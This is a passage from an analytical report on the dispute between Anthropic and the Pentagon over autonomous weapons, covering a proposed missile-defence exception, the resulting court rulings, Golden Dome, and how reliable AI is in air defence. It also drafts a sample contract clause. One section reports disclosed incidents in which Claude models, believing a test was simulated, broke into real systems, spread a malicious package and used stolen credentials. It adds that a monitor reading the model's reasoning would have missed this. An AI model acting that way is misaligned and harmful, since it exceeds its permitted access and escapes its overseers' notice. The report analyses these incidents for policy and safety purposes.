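There is better evidence about where the negotiation ended up. Michael's podcast account agrees with Anthropic that the company offered an exception for missile defence. Michael also told the news site Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable to automation in that case. Since this went against Michael's own side, it deserves more weight than either side's account of the phone call. (Both sides had interests to protect. Anthropic was suing the government, and The Next Web reports that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a competitor.)

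### Ninety seconds, a swarm and a laser

Michael's first scenario concerns Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which would put American weapons in space. In it, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael told Pirate Wires that stationing people in orbit to find and shoot at the missile is impractical. AI might have to distinguish a warhead from a decoy or from the missile's body, and choose a weapon to suit its path.

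The 90-second limit would not by itself rule out human approval, since a ship's crew has about as long before a subsonic missile arrives and can still approve a shot. But an interceptor in orbit might need much of that time to reach its target, and Michael's main point was that operators may not be able to tell "with their own eyes" what they are shooting at. If they can't, their approval would add little but delay.

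Michael considered automatic fire low-risk in this case because it happens in space and the target is "something that's trying to get you". His argument is fairly persuasive, since few harmless objects in space behave like an incoming warhead, and mistaking a decoy for one wastes an interceptor but kills nobody. But a shield for a whole country hardly fits the "local defense" that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review, so the weapon in Michael's best example would probably need that review.

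The second scenario was a drone swarm, and Michael says that Anthropic offered an exception for that too. He does not specify whose swarm it was. He probably meant a saturation attack on American forces by an enemy swarm, because he mentions it straight after the Chinese missile. If he meant an American swarm hunting for targets, the exception would have allowed most of what the red line prohibited.

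In the third scenario, a laser autonomously shoots down drones while soldiers sleep on a base. Michael asked "who could oppose" that. Many people wouldn't oppose it if the base were in a war zone and somebody were awake to supervise the laser. Without a supervisor, the laser would lose its exemption under the Pentagon's own directive. There is more reason to oppose using such a laser over Texas, where border officers used one on party balloons.

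Anthropic's willingness to grant exceptions did not satisfy Michael, who said on the podcast that "exceptions doesn't work" because nobody could predict every use of AI "for the next 20 years". A Pentagon official similarly told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

This argument has some merit. A list written in 2026 will omit weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and a navy that has built its software around one model can't replace it immediately. Trump and Hegseth themselves allowed six months for removing Claude. But the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was for two years, not 20, and the parties could have added to the list whenever they renewed it. An exception can also describe a category of weapon instead of listing scenarios, as the Pentagon's own directive does. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would lose the sole right to interpret the categories.

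Michael also doubted that Anthropic would stay committed once a war had started, saying on the podcast that the Pentagon needed "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle". The government's case for this relied partly on a conversation with a software contractor in which an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Albergotti describes what appears to be the same incident, an inquiry to Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied expressing concern. The California court noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection, and that the record did not show what the "questioning" was about or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything.

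Pentagon officials also disagreed in public about what they wanted. The chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. About a week later, Michael said on the podcast that the Pentagon needed a partner on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". Parnell may have meant only weapons without any human involvement, but a supplier that heard both statements had reason to want the limit in writing.

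### Anthropic's case for keeping the limit

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that, judging by its training and tests, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare safely. In its brief, the company stresses that an error could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians. Because this objection concerns current models, better ones could in principle remove it. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, rests partly on the view that existing law does not account for what AI makes possible.

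Anthropic said it was not trying to run military operations. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had told the department that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had never obstructed an operation, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon had used Claude under these limits for more than a year, and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

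This part of Anthropic's case is strong. A supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and a customer that dislikes the terms may buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere is harder when the product has what Hegseth called "exquisite capabilities" and is already installed on classified networks. Horowitz told The Washington Post that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be "a reliable vendor", while Anthropic worried about misuse of its technology.

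Reliability alone does not explain why Anthropic would allow missile defence. If Claude makes too many mistakes to select targets for an attack, it may also make too many to tell a missile from an airliner. The exception makes sense only if mistakes usually do less harm in defence than in attack, or if holding fire does more. Both are plausible when the target is a warhead in space or a missile skimming the open sea. The Patriot shootdowns show that neither can be assumed where many friendly aircraft are flying. The phrase "missile defense and similar uses" does not distinguish between these settings.

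### Three arrangements when seconds count

Anthropic says it offered a standing exception, a clause agreed beforehand that permits a category of use such as missile defence. The administration's side says Anthropic asked for case-by-case permission, which would require the military to ask the developer each time. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", under which only the law and Pentagon policy would limit the military's use.

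Permission by telephone would not work in Michael's missile scenario. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds to reach someone at Anthropic with authority to decide, a minute to explain the situation and 30 seconds to get an answer. The call would take 110 seconds, but the missile would arrive in 90. The call would also add no useful check, because the person at Anthropic would not have the radar picture, IFF replies or a list of friendly flights.

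In an actual attack, the crew could fire without calling Anthropic, which cannot block a deployed model. The Pentagon would be breaking its contract to save a city, and any legal dispute would come afterwards. The requirement is more likely to do harm years earlier, because few engineers would build a model into a missile defence system if its terms required a phone call before use, and few commanders would accept such a system.

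Case-by-case permission is less absurd if the developer gives it before deployment, because no one would need to call the developer during an attack. But the Pentagon would still need the developer's consent for each new project, which is much of what Michael objected to.

| | Standing exception | Permission case by case | All lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost during an attack | None | The length of the call, or none if agreed before deployment | None |
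| A new kind of defensive weapon | Allowed if it fits the wording, otherwise the contract needs a change | The developer decides | Allowed if lawful |
| A swarm that searches for targets to attack | Prohibited | Prohibited unless the developer agrees | Allowed if lawful |
| Doubtful cases | Both sides interpret the contract, and may disagree | The developer decides | The Pentagon decides, within the law |

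Under either a standing exception or "all lawful uses", the developer has agreed long before a hypersonic missile is launched, so the weapon can fire as quickly as its crew and software allow. The scenario is a good argument against having to phone the developer for permission, but it gives no reason to prefer "all lawful uses" to a well-written exception. To support that preference, Michael needed the separate argument that nobody can foresee what future weapons will require.

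If a standing exception is worded unclearly, a commander may not know whether it covers a new laser and so would still have to ask the developer. The exception removes the need to ask only if the people who install the weapon can tell from the wording what is permitted.

### The break, and an email a few days later

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

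Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either of the two uses (Fortune, 2026). At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to apply the label and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

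The negotiators were still talking on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei updated contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice, dated 3 March, of its designation. On 5 March Michael posted that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Weapons may not have been the last obstacle. In an internal memo, Amodei described the final sticking point as a phrase about bulk data, according to techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*, which appears to repost another outlet's news report. Michael also complained on the podcast that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon collect public information about people in bulk. If Amodei's memo is accurate, the two sides had largely settled the weapons clause, or at least stopped fighting over it, by the time the talks collapsed.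 The "very close" email fits that account but does not prove it, because it does not list the points that were still open.

### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. The California case concerned a 2010 law on the Pentagon's sensitive information systems, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The court issued a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and the court did not accept this as a justification.

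The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they reviewed it, citing the risk of a court managing the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had "ample support" to conclude that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals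 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's red line was right. The California court examined why the government had punished the company and whether it had followed the law, and accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The D.C. Circuit left the Secretary to balance the risks of a new technology, so it did not find that the limit would have endangered anyone. A company can suffer retaliation or lose a government contract whether or not it is right about missile defence.

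On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would not put the missile defence exception into a contract, because Anthropic is asking the court to remove the label, not to make the Pentagon buy Claude on its terms.

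## What a general-purpose AI model would do in a defensive system

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot went into service decades before general-purpose AI models existed, and they run on software that engineers wrote for each weapon. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about missile defence for three months, but it is still unclear which part of the work Claude would have done.

A general-purpose model would mainly let a defensive system use more kinds of information. Phalanx's computer measures how an object moves. A model such as Claude or Gemini can also read an intelligence report, a list of expected flights or a transcript of a radio call, and compare it with a radar track. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this kind of outside information, but a model could not have used it either, because it never reached the battery.

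### Six jobs, from the office to the launcher

The table starts with the job farthest from firing. The times are rough estimates based on the ships and batteries described earlier.

| Job | Time available | Cost of an error | Can a person check the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test code | Weeks to months | The same fault in every weapon that runs the code | Yes, by review and trials |
| Plan where to place defences | Hours to weeks | A gap in cover, or a battery too close to an air route | Yes, with maps and simulations |
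| Combine sensor reports | Seconds | A false track, or two objects shown as one | Only if the separate reports stay visible |
| Rank threats | Seconds | A real missile left until too late | The top few, but not hundreds |
| Recommend shots | Up to about a minute, sometimes none | A wasted interceptor, or a friendly aircraft shot down | Sometimes, if other evidence is at hand |
| Order fire | Seconds or less | The same, with no approval in between | Only by a veto, or afterwards |

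Writing code looks like the safest job because engineers have time to review and test the result. Contractors already do some of this with Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they sell the government products "created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees", though these need not be weapons. But a fault in code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, can spread to every copy of a weapon and stay hidden for years. Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were a fault of this sort. AI could also speed up the review of test data, as an attendee at a Pentagon industry event suggested in Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). But if the same model writes the code and reviews the tests, a misunderstanding that causes a fault can also keep the model from catching it.

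Planning also leaves time for checks. The Pentagon's prototype programme Thunderforge uses AI agents for military planning, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal*. A planner can see a gap in radar cover on a map, but other mistakes are harder to see, such as placing Patriot radars so close together that they produce false tracks.

The checks get much weaker once an attack begins. Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a prototype at Fort Bliss in August for the planned defence of Guam, the American island in the western Pacific. The prototype merges data from several missile defence systems, continuously examines hundreds of tracks and recommends a weapon for each threat. Operators otherwise do much of this work with documents, voice calls and manual calculations, so the software could remove a source of error. But an operator who needed 10 seconds to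 check each of 300 tracks would take 50 minutes. In practice, the operator will check the few tracks at the top of the list and trust the software about the rest.

The same problem exists in attack planning. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says that people who approve a machine's target list are still "becoming reliant on these AIs to choose these targets". The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command has already used a general-purpose model, Claude, in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

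A system's job may also change over time. Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, began by identifying objects of interest. It can now track targets and recommend weapons against them, according to The Space Review. A model that a developer approves for combining sensor reports could later be used to recommend shots, unless the developer's terms specify which job is permitted.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield in Emil Michael's example of a 90-second attack, is the largest programme in which these choices will come up. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, estimated its cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The system is meant to connect existing radars and interceptors with new ones, some in orbit, and its command software must assign interceptors to incoming missiles.

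The case for AI in that software rests partly on the growing number of missiles a defender might face. An attendee at the 2025 industry event told Defense One that planners used to expect perhaps a dozen missiles from North Korea or Iran, but now have to consider hundreds from Russia or China. Slides from the event mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which officials did not explain. Speaking elsewhere that week, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described software that recommends interceptions while people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He thought the software could cut a crew from a dozen people to two.

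Others would go further. Lisa Porter, a former deputy head of Pentagon research, argues that the timelines require command software that makes decisions without human input (reported in Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Wald's colleague Patrick Biltgen called the human "the weak point in the loop" in SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at center* (2025). Guetlein himself described a more flexible arrangement in September 2026, in which people could approve everything in peacetime and automation would increase as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this leaves open who adjusts the level of automation. They also ask what happens when an enemy learns what triggers a change.

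The software exists at least as a prototype. A consortium of nine companies demonstrated it live, and Guetlein said in March that it was "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems and on course for operational use by 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. The programme's first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June, focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

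Less is public about what kind of AI Golden Dome uses, because the Pentagon has not disclosed the design. The clearest description comes from Major General Frank Lozano in Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). The Army wants to adapt its Guam equipment for Golden Dome. Engineers would list what operators do at each console, identify the data behind each decision, write a "decision rubric" and then code algorithms to apply it. At certain trigger points, the software would have to return the decision to a person. Such a system is much closer to the doctrine statements in Aegis than to a chatbot. Lockheed Martin's "algorithmic shot selection", which draws on thousands of simulations, also sounds like purpose-built software.

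Suppliers are nevertheless offering general-purpose models. Oracle advertises a cloud platform for Golden Dome that can run large language models, the type of AI behind Claude and GPT. Scale AI has agreed with the weapons maker BAE Systems to bring Scale's generative AI platform to military systems (Scale AI, 2026). Neither announcement describes a language model that fires interceptors.

### The search for a threat identifier

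In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI to identify space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their descriptions of threats current. The new software would combine radar, video, satellite images and classified intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert.

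The request does not specify what kind of model to use. A language model is well suited to reading intelligence reports, but telling two objects apart on radar probably requires specialised software, so a winning product might use both.

The project is about identification, but its output could be used almost anywhere in the table above. The office wants alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or an automated process. It also wants direct connections to automated command systems. The data would arrive at 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. No operator could read that much, so a person could check the alerts only against whatever evidence the software displayed. Peck reports a maximum delay of five seconds, preferably two, but no limit on false alarms. Contractors only have to show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over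 existing systems. For a weapon that fires automatically, the false alarm rate would matter at least as much as the delay.

### Does the reliability argument cover a missile?

In his February statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make AI systems more reliable.

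The point about judgement applies much less when the target is a missile over open water, because the system mainly has to identify the object as a missile, which is a matter of accuracy.

Accuracy is easier to measure on a narrow task, but it is not guaranteed. Amodei's statement includes no error rate for missile identification or any other task. His argument is therefore a reasonable default for an untested use, but weak evidence of how Claude would perform on a particular task. The California court described the general problem similarly, saying that large language models can reflect mistaken judgements from their training data and that the risk grows when they act with little or no supervision.

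*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, German Aerospace Center, 2025) reports the one direct experiment on using a general-purpose model to assign interceptors. In the simulation, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned ten interceptors to ten incoming targets to defend three sites. At each update, the program sent the model the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and site priorities. The model returned ten numbers, one target for each interceptor, and ordinary guidance software steered the interceptors until the next update. The interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached a protected zone.

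That result is respectable for a model not trained for air defence, but older assignment algorithms performed about as well in the same scenario. Autenrieb and Ostermann see it as an advantage that engineers did not have to set the weights for distance, speed and priority by hand. Still, the results alone give a navy little reason to replace its software. The experiment also did not test the step that went wrong in 2003, because every simulated target was a threat and the model never had to reject an airliner.

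This suggests a problem for anyone who wants an exception for narrow tasks. Narrowing a task makes it easier to test a general-purpose model on it, but also easier to write specialised software that does the job faster. A general model is most useful when the evidence is varied and the situation is unusual, which is also when its reliability is hardest to establish.

### What a million tests would prove

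Engineers can state some of the limits of a rule-based weapon in advance. If Phalanx is programmed to engage only objects within a certain range of speeds, a working gun will not fire at anything slower or faster. Other purpose-built software can be less transparent. An image classifier trained to recognise drones may be as hard to inspect as a language model, but it is easier to test because it accepts one type of input and gives only a few possible answers.

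For a general-purpose model, testers would have to rely mostly on trials. Patriot in 2003 would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 friendly flights to keep fratricides to 1% of its engagements. A standard rule of thumb says that if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/n. To show a rate of one in 450,000, testers would need

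n = 3 × 450,000 = 1.35 million trials without an error.

At two seconds a trial, one copy of a model would finish the trials in about 31 days, and a hundred copies would finish in less than eight hours, so running that many is feasible. The hard part is making them resemble a real war, since a million easy flights are a poor test of how the model would handle a damaged transponder or two radars that interfere with each other. Every new version would also have to go through the trials again, and Hegseth called in his January memorandum for the latest models within 30 days of their release.

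Engineers can limit the damage by putting ordinary software around the model. Autenrieb and Ostermann's program checked that each answer was a valid row of numbers, repeated the query if it was not, and switched to a conventional algorithm after repeated failures or a delay. Such checks do not catch a correctly formatted answer that sends an interceptor at the wrong object. Catching that error would need a separate test of the object itself, such as a speed limit that the model cannot override.

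### Two seconds is sometimes too long

GPT-4o-mini took one to two seconds to answer each query in the German simulation. The measurement dates from November 2025, and the model was a small one reached over a network. Autenrieb and Ostermann expect compact, locally hosted models to be faster. The Pentagon's 2026 search has a similar target of two seconds, but that target covers the whole process from the arrival of data to the display.

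A query to the model could take up to two seconds, in which a missile at 850 metres per second travels 1.7 km. If the ship intercepts the missile at 5 km, the crew has 16 seconds to decide. One query could leave them 14 seconds and a repeated query 12, which is still enough for a person who needs 10. If the ship intercepts at 13 km, the crew has no time to spare even without the model. The missile that reached USS Gravely's last line of defence was five or six seconds away, so a single query could have taken a third of that time.

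Active protection systems on tanks react in a fraction of a second, too fast for a general-purpose model to run the engagement. A model could help write or test their software.

### Decoys and unfamiliar objects

Michael wanted AI to separate warheads from decoys, and Guetlein testified in April that adversaries are adopting decoys and other "penetration aids". Telling them apart is especially hard in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon decoy more than a heavy warhead.

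A general-purpose model might help if an intelligence report described a new decoy, because it could use the report before engineers rewrote any rules. It could also recognise that a slow, shiny object over Texas might be a party balloon. But the signatures of Chinese or Russian decoys are mostly secret, so a model trained on public data would probably know little about them. No model can recover a difference that the sensors did not measure. The Defense Innovation Unit seems to recognise this, since in February 2026 it also looked for new sensors that could distinguish decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

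Unfamiliar inputs can cause both fixed-rule systems and general models to fail. A fixed-rule system will fire at anything that meets its criteria, as Patriot did. A general model may detect that an input is odd, or may treat it as normal and give a confident answer. An enemy could also try to mislead the model with a false report, which would have no effect on a gun that uses only radar data. The German simulation tested none of this, because its targets flew steadily towards the sites without manoeuvring.

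### Models that discounted the evidence

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence of models explaining away what they saw. In 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic then showed other copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers added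 stronger hints to the original record, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, was about 30%. Anthropic had not found signs of misalignment this severe in its tests before release.

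Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped The Intercept obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts, objected that the same technology now informs military decisions. This resembles air defence, where a system also has to give up its first account of the situation when the evidence changes. Missile crews also train with simulated attacks, and a model that mistook a live track for an exercise might treat a launch as harmless.

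But the 80% and 30% figures come from a test that researchers built around a task with no permitted solution, so they are not error rates for a weapon. The models in the original incidents also worked for 10 to 34 hours with many tools, without the usual safeguards and under instructions to attack something. A model that returns ten numbers every two seconds has far less opportunity to pursue a bad plan. The incidents are strong evidence against letting a model run a missile battery overnight, but much weaker evidence against letting it assign interceptors to targets that other software has confirmed.

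A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The copies that saw only the evidence did better. So in a command centre, a second system that checks a model's output should probably receive the radar data and flight lists without the model's conclusion.

### What refusal costs

Keeping AI out of a defensive system can also kill people. On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that nobody fired an interceptor. They treat this as a failure to tell the two drones apart.

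A model that compared the friendly drone's planned route with the radar picture might have noticed a second aircraft, if it had received the right data in time. The argument for firing quickly is also stronger here than in most cases, because the friendly aircraft had no crew. If the base had shot at both drones, it would probably have lost one friendly drone, whereas the same policy at the Patriot batteries in 2003 would have killed airmen.

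Other failures that Gopalaswamy and Dant list have less to do with software. Drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody had authority to act. A better classifier might have helped establish intent, but it would not have given anyone authority to act.

A developer that refuses to let its model fire weapons because the model is too unreliable could still support automatic public warnings. A false warning sends people to shelters for no reason, but that does far less harm than a false shot. Israel's civil defence command lets a radar detection trigger a public warning within seconds, with no person involved.

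When one developer refuses, the armed forces can usually turn to purpose-built software or another company's model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. The lives at stake in Anthropic's refusal are those that Claude would have saved and its replacement does not, and the replacement could be less reliable. If every leading developer refused, many more lives could be lost, at least in jobs that purpose-built software does badly.

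## How a defensive exception could be written, and the cases that test it

A developer that keeps its model out of every autonomous weapon also keeps it out of missile defence, where it might have saved lives. If the developer instead accepts all lawful uses, it leaves the limits to its customer. A third option is to keep the red line and add an exception for defence, as Anthropic says it offered to do. But an engineer could not tell whether a new laser qualifies from the only public description of that offer, "missile defense and similar uses".

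### Four ways to draw the line

An exception can depend on what the weapon is for, what it fires at, when and where it fires, or whether a person can stop it. Each of these tests leads to different mistakes when used alone.

| Test | Wrongly admits | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: defence only | A strike on a launcher before it fires | Very little |
| Target: objects, not people | A drone that hunts for radars | Very little, unless the objects must also be uncrewed |
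| Circumstances: an attack under way, in a set place and time | Automatic fire at people who storm a base | A tank's protection system, if it must stay off until the first shot |
| Supervision: a person can stop it | An attacking swarm that somebody is watching | A tank's protection system, whose crew cannot stop a shot |

Representative Barrett of Michigan proposed a purpose test in June 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would restrict AI only in "offensive lethal force" and does not define "offensive". In a war, almost any attack protects somebody on the attacker's side, so a commander could describe most strikes as defensive. (The amendment also refers to an exception in its subsection (b), but that subsection only defines a term.)

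A target test is easier to check, because engineers can read a weapon's list of permitted targets. But it would allow the Israeli Harpy drone, which Tan describes as able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, because a radar is an object. Harpy is an attack weapon, and radars often have crews. A stricter test would permit fire only at objects with nobody aboard. That would rule out Harpy's usual targets, but it would also prevent a defensive weapon from firing at a bomber that is seconds from hitting a ship.

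Limiting the circumstances of use, which is also central to the Red Cross proposal, keeps a weapon from roaming in search of targets. But a test that allowed use only after an attack had begun would leave a tank unprotected until after the first rocket, so the test also has to cover attacks that a commander expects.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 4 June, includes an exception based on both purpose and supervision. It would not prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept "incoming threats", as long as "human supervision remains part of the operational design". This wording is short and would clearly protect Phalanx. But a person running towards a gate could also be an incoming threat, and the experiments on supervisors give little reason to rely so heavily on supervision.

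A clause could require a weapon to pass all four tests. It would then wrongly allow a weapon only if all four tests failed to exclude it, which is much less likely than a single test failing to do so. But it would also wrongly exclude more weapons, because failing any one test is enough to exclude a weapon. Each test in a combined clause therefore needs to be a little looser than it would be alone.

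### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration. It does not come from any contract or bill, and its numbers are placeholders.

> The customer may use the model in a weapon that fires without an operator approving each shot, provided that:
>
> 1. the weapon fires only to stop an attack on people, or on an installation, ship, aircraft or vehicle with people in it;
> 2. it fires only at uncrewed objects in flight that are heading for what it protects, and an operator approves any shot at an object that may have people aboard;
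> 3. a named commander has authorised automatic fire in a stated area, for no more than 12 hours at a time, because an attack is under way or likely and would leave no time to approve each shot;
> 4. a trained operator is on duty, can see which mode the weapon is in, can stop it between engagements, and has information about nearby aircraft that does not come from the model;
> 5. the customer has tested this version of the model in this weapon, against realistic threats and against the harmless objects common in that area, and its rates of false alarms and missed threats are within the limits in the annex;
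> 6. the customer records the sensor data, the model's output, the weapon's mode and the operator's actions for every automatic engagement and near miss, and within 30 days shows the records to an inspector with a security clearance.
>
> Nobody needs the developer's permission during an attack. Later changes in law or Pentagon policy do not widen this clause. The clause expires after two years unless both sides renew it.

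The supervision condition is deliberately modest. The tank system meets it because the crew can switch the system off between engagements. The condition also requires the kind of independent information that helped some Patriot crews hold fire.

The conditions on tests and records are based on the Senate bills. Kelly's bill requires records of target data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions. It also calls for adversarial tests with jamming and false signals, and new tests after any significant software update. Its incident repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would include cases where a system chose a wrong target but nobody fired. Patriot crews had seen false missile tracks of this kind before White's death, but the warning had not reached every unit.

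Under a second bill, from Senator Adam Schiff, tests "may" check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. The annex to a developer's clause should require these checks and give the crew's error rates as well as the machine's.

A limit of 12 hours is cruder than it looks. Mistakes depend on r, the rate at which harmless lookalikes appear, as well as on t, the hours in automatic mode. If one appears every 1,000 hours on the open sea, 12 hours carries an expected 0.012 mistakes. If one appears every 10 hours beside an air route, the same 12 hours carries 1.2. The parties could instead agree on an acceptable number of mistakes, m, and derive the time from it:

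t = m / r.

With m = 0.01, the gun may stay in automatic mode for 10 hours at sea but only six minutes beside the air route. Six minutes is enough for a short raid but not for a night's watch, and the clause is meant to draw roughly that distinction. However, r has to come from recorded traffic, and a navy that has just arrived in a region may have to guess it.

### Seven hard cases

The table compares the sample clause, which determines whether a developer permits a use, with the Pentagon's 2023 exemption for supervised defence, which determines only whether senior officials must review a weapon.

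| Case | Sample clause | Exempt from senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for a ship | Allowed | Yes |
| Drones over a base near civilian air traffic | Allowed in a raid, after local tests | Yes, in a raid |
| Aircraft that may have a crew | An operator must approve | Yes, if the attack is time-critical |
| Interceptor drone that chases targets past the perimeter | Allowed in the stated area, at drones still heading in | Unclear, because "local" has no set distance |
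| Automatic fire at a launch site | Prohibited | Probably not |
| Space-based interceptor | Allowed at a warhead on its way, not at a rocket still climbing | Probably not |
| Defence of an armed drone on an attack mission | Prohibited | Yes |

The missile is the easy case, provided that the ship is not beside a busy air route.

At **a base near civilian traffic**, a single drone hovering over the fence leaves time for human approval, so automatic fire is not allowed. An attack by thirty drones at once may qualify for the exception, but only if the weapon's tests included airliners on approach, light aircraft, birds and balloons. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (Schiff, 2026), a U.S. Senate bill, takes a similar view. It copies the Pentagon's exemption almost word for word but withdraws it where the weapon's zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian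 infrastructure". Senior officials would have to certify that such a weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones in crowded surroundings.

Schiff's condition oddly applies to weapons that protect bases and crewed platforms but not to those that protect uncrewed vehicles. A gun on an uncrewed vessel in a city harbour would not need the review required for the same gun on a crewed ship at the next pier. The sample clause does not mention where missed rounds and wreckage land, and the commander's stated area ought to include that ground.

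Requiring human approval before firing on an aircraft that may have a crew is the safer default, because it may be a friendly jet with a broken transponder, like the Tornado in 2003. But waiting for approval could make a ship miss its only chance to stop a bomber.

The clause would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, however, because it covers only automatic fire and the Patriot crew approved that shot. A developer worried about such cases should also apply the conditions on tests and outside information to models that only recommend shots.

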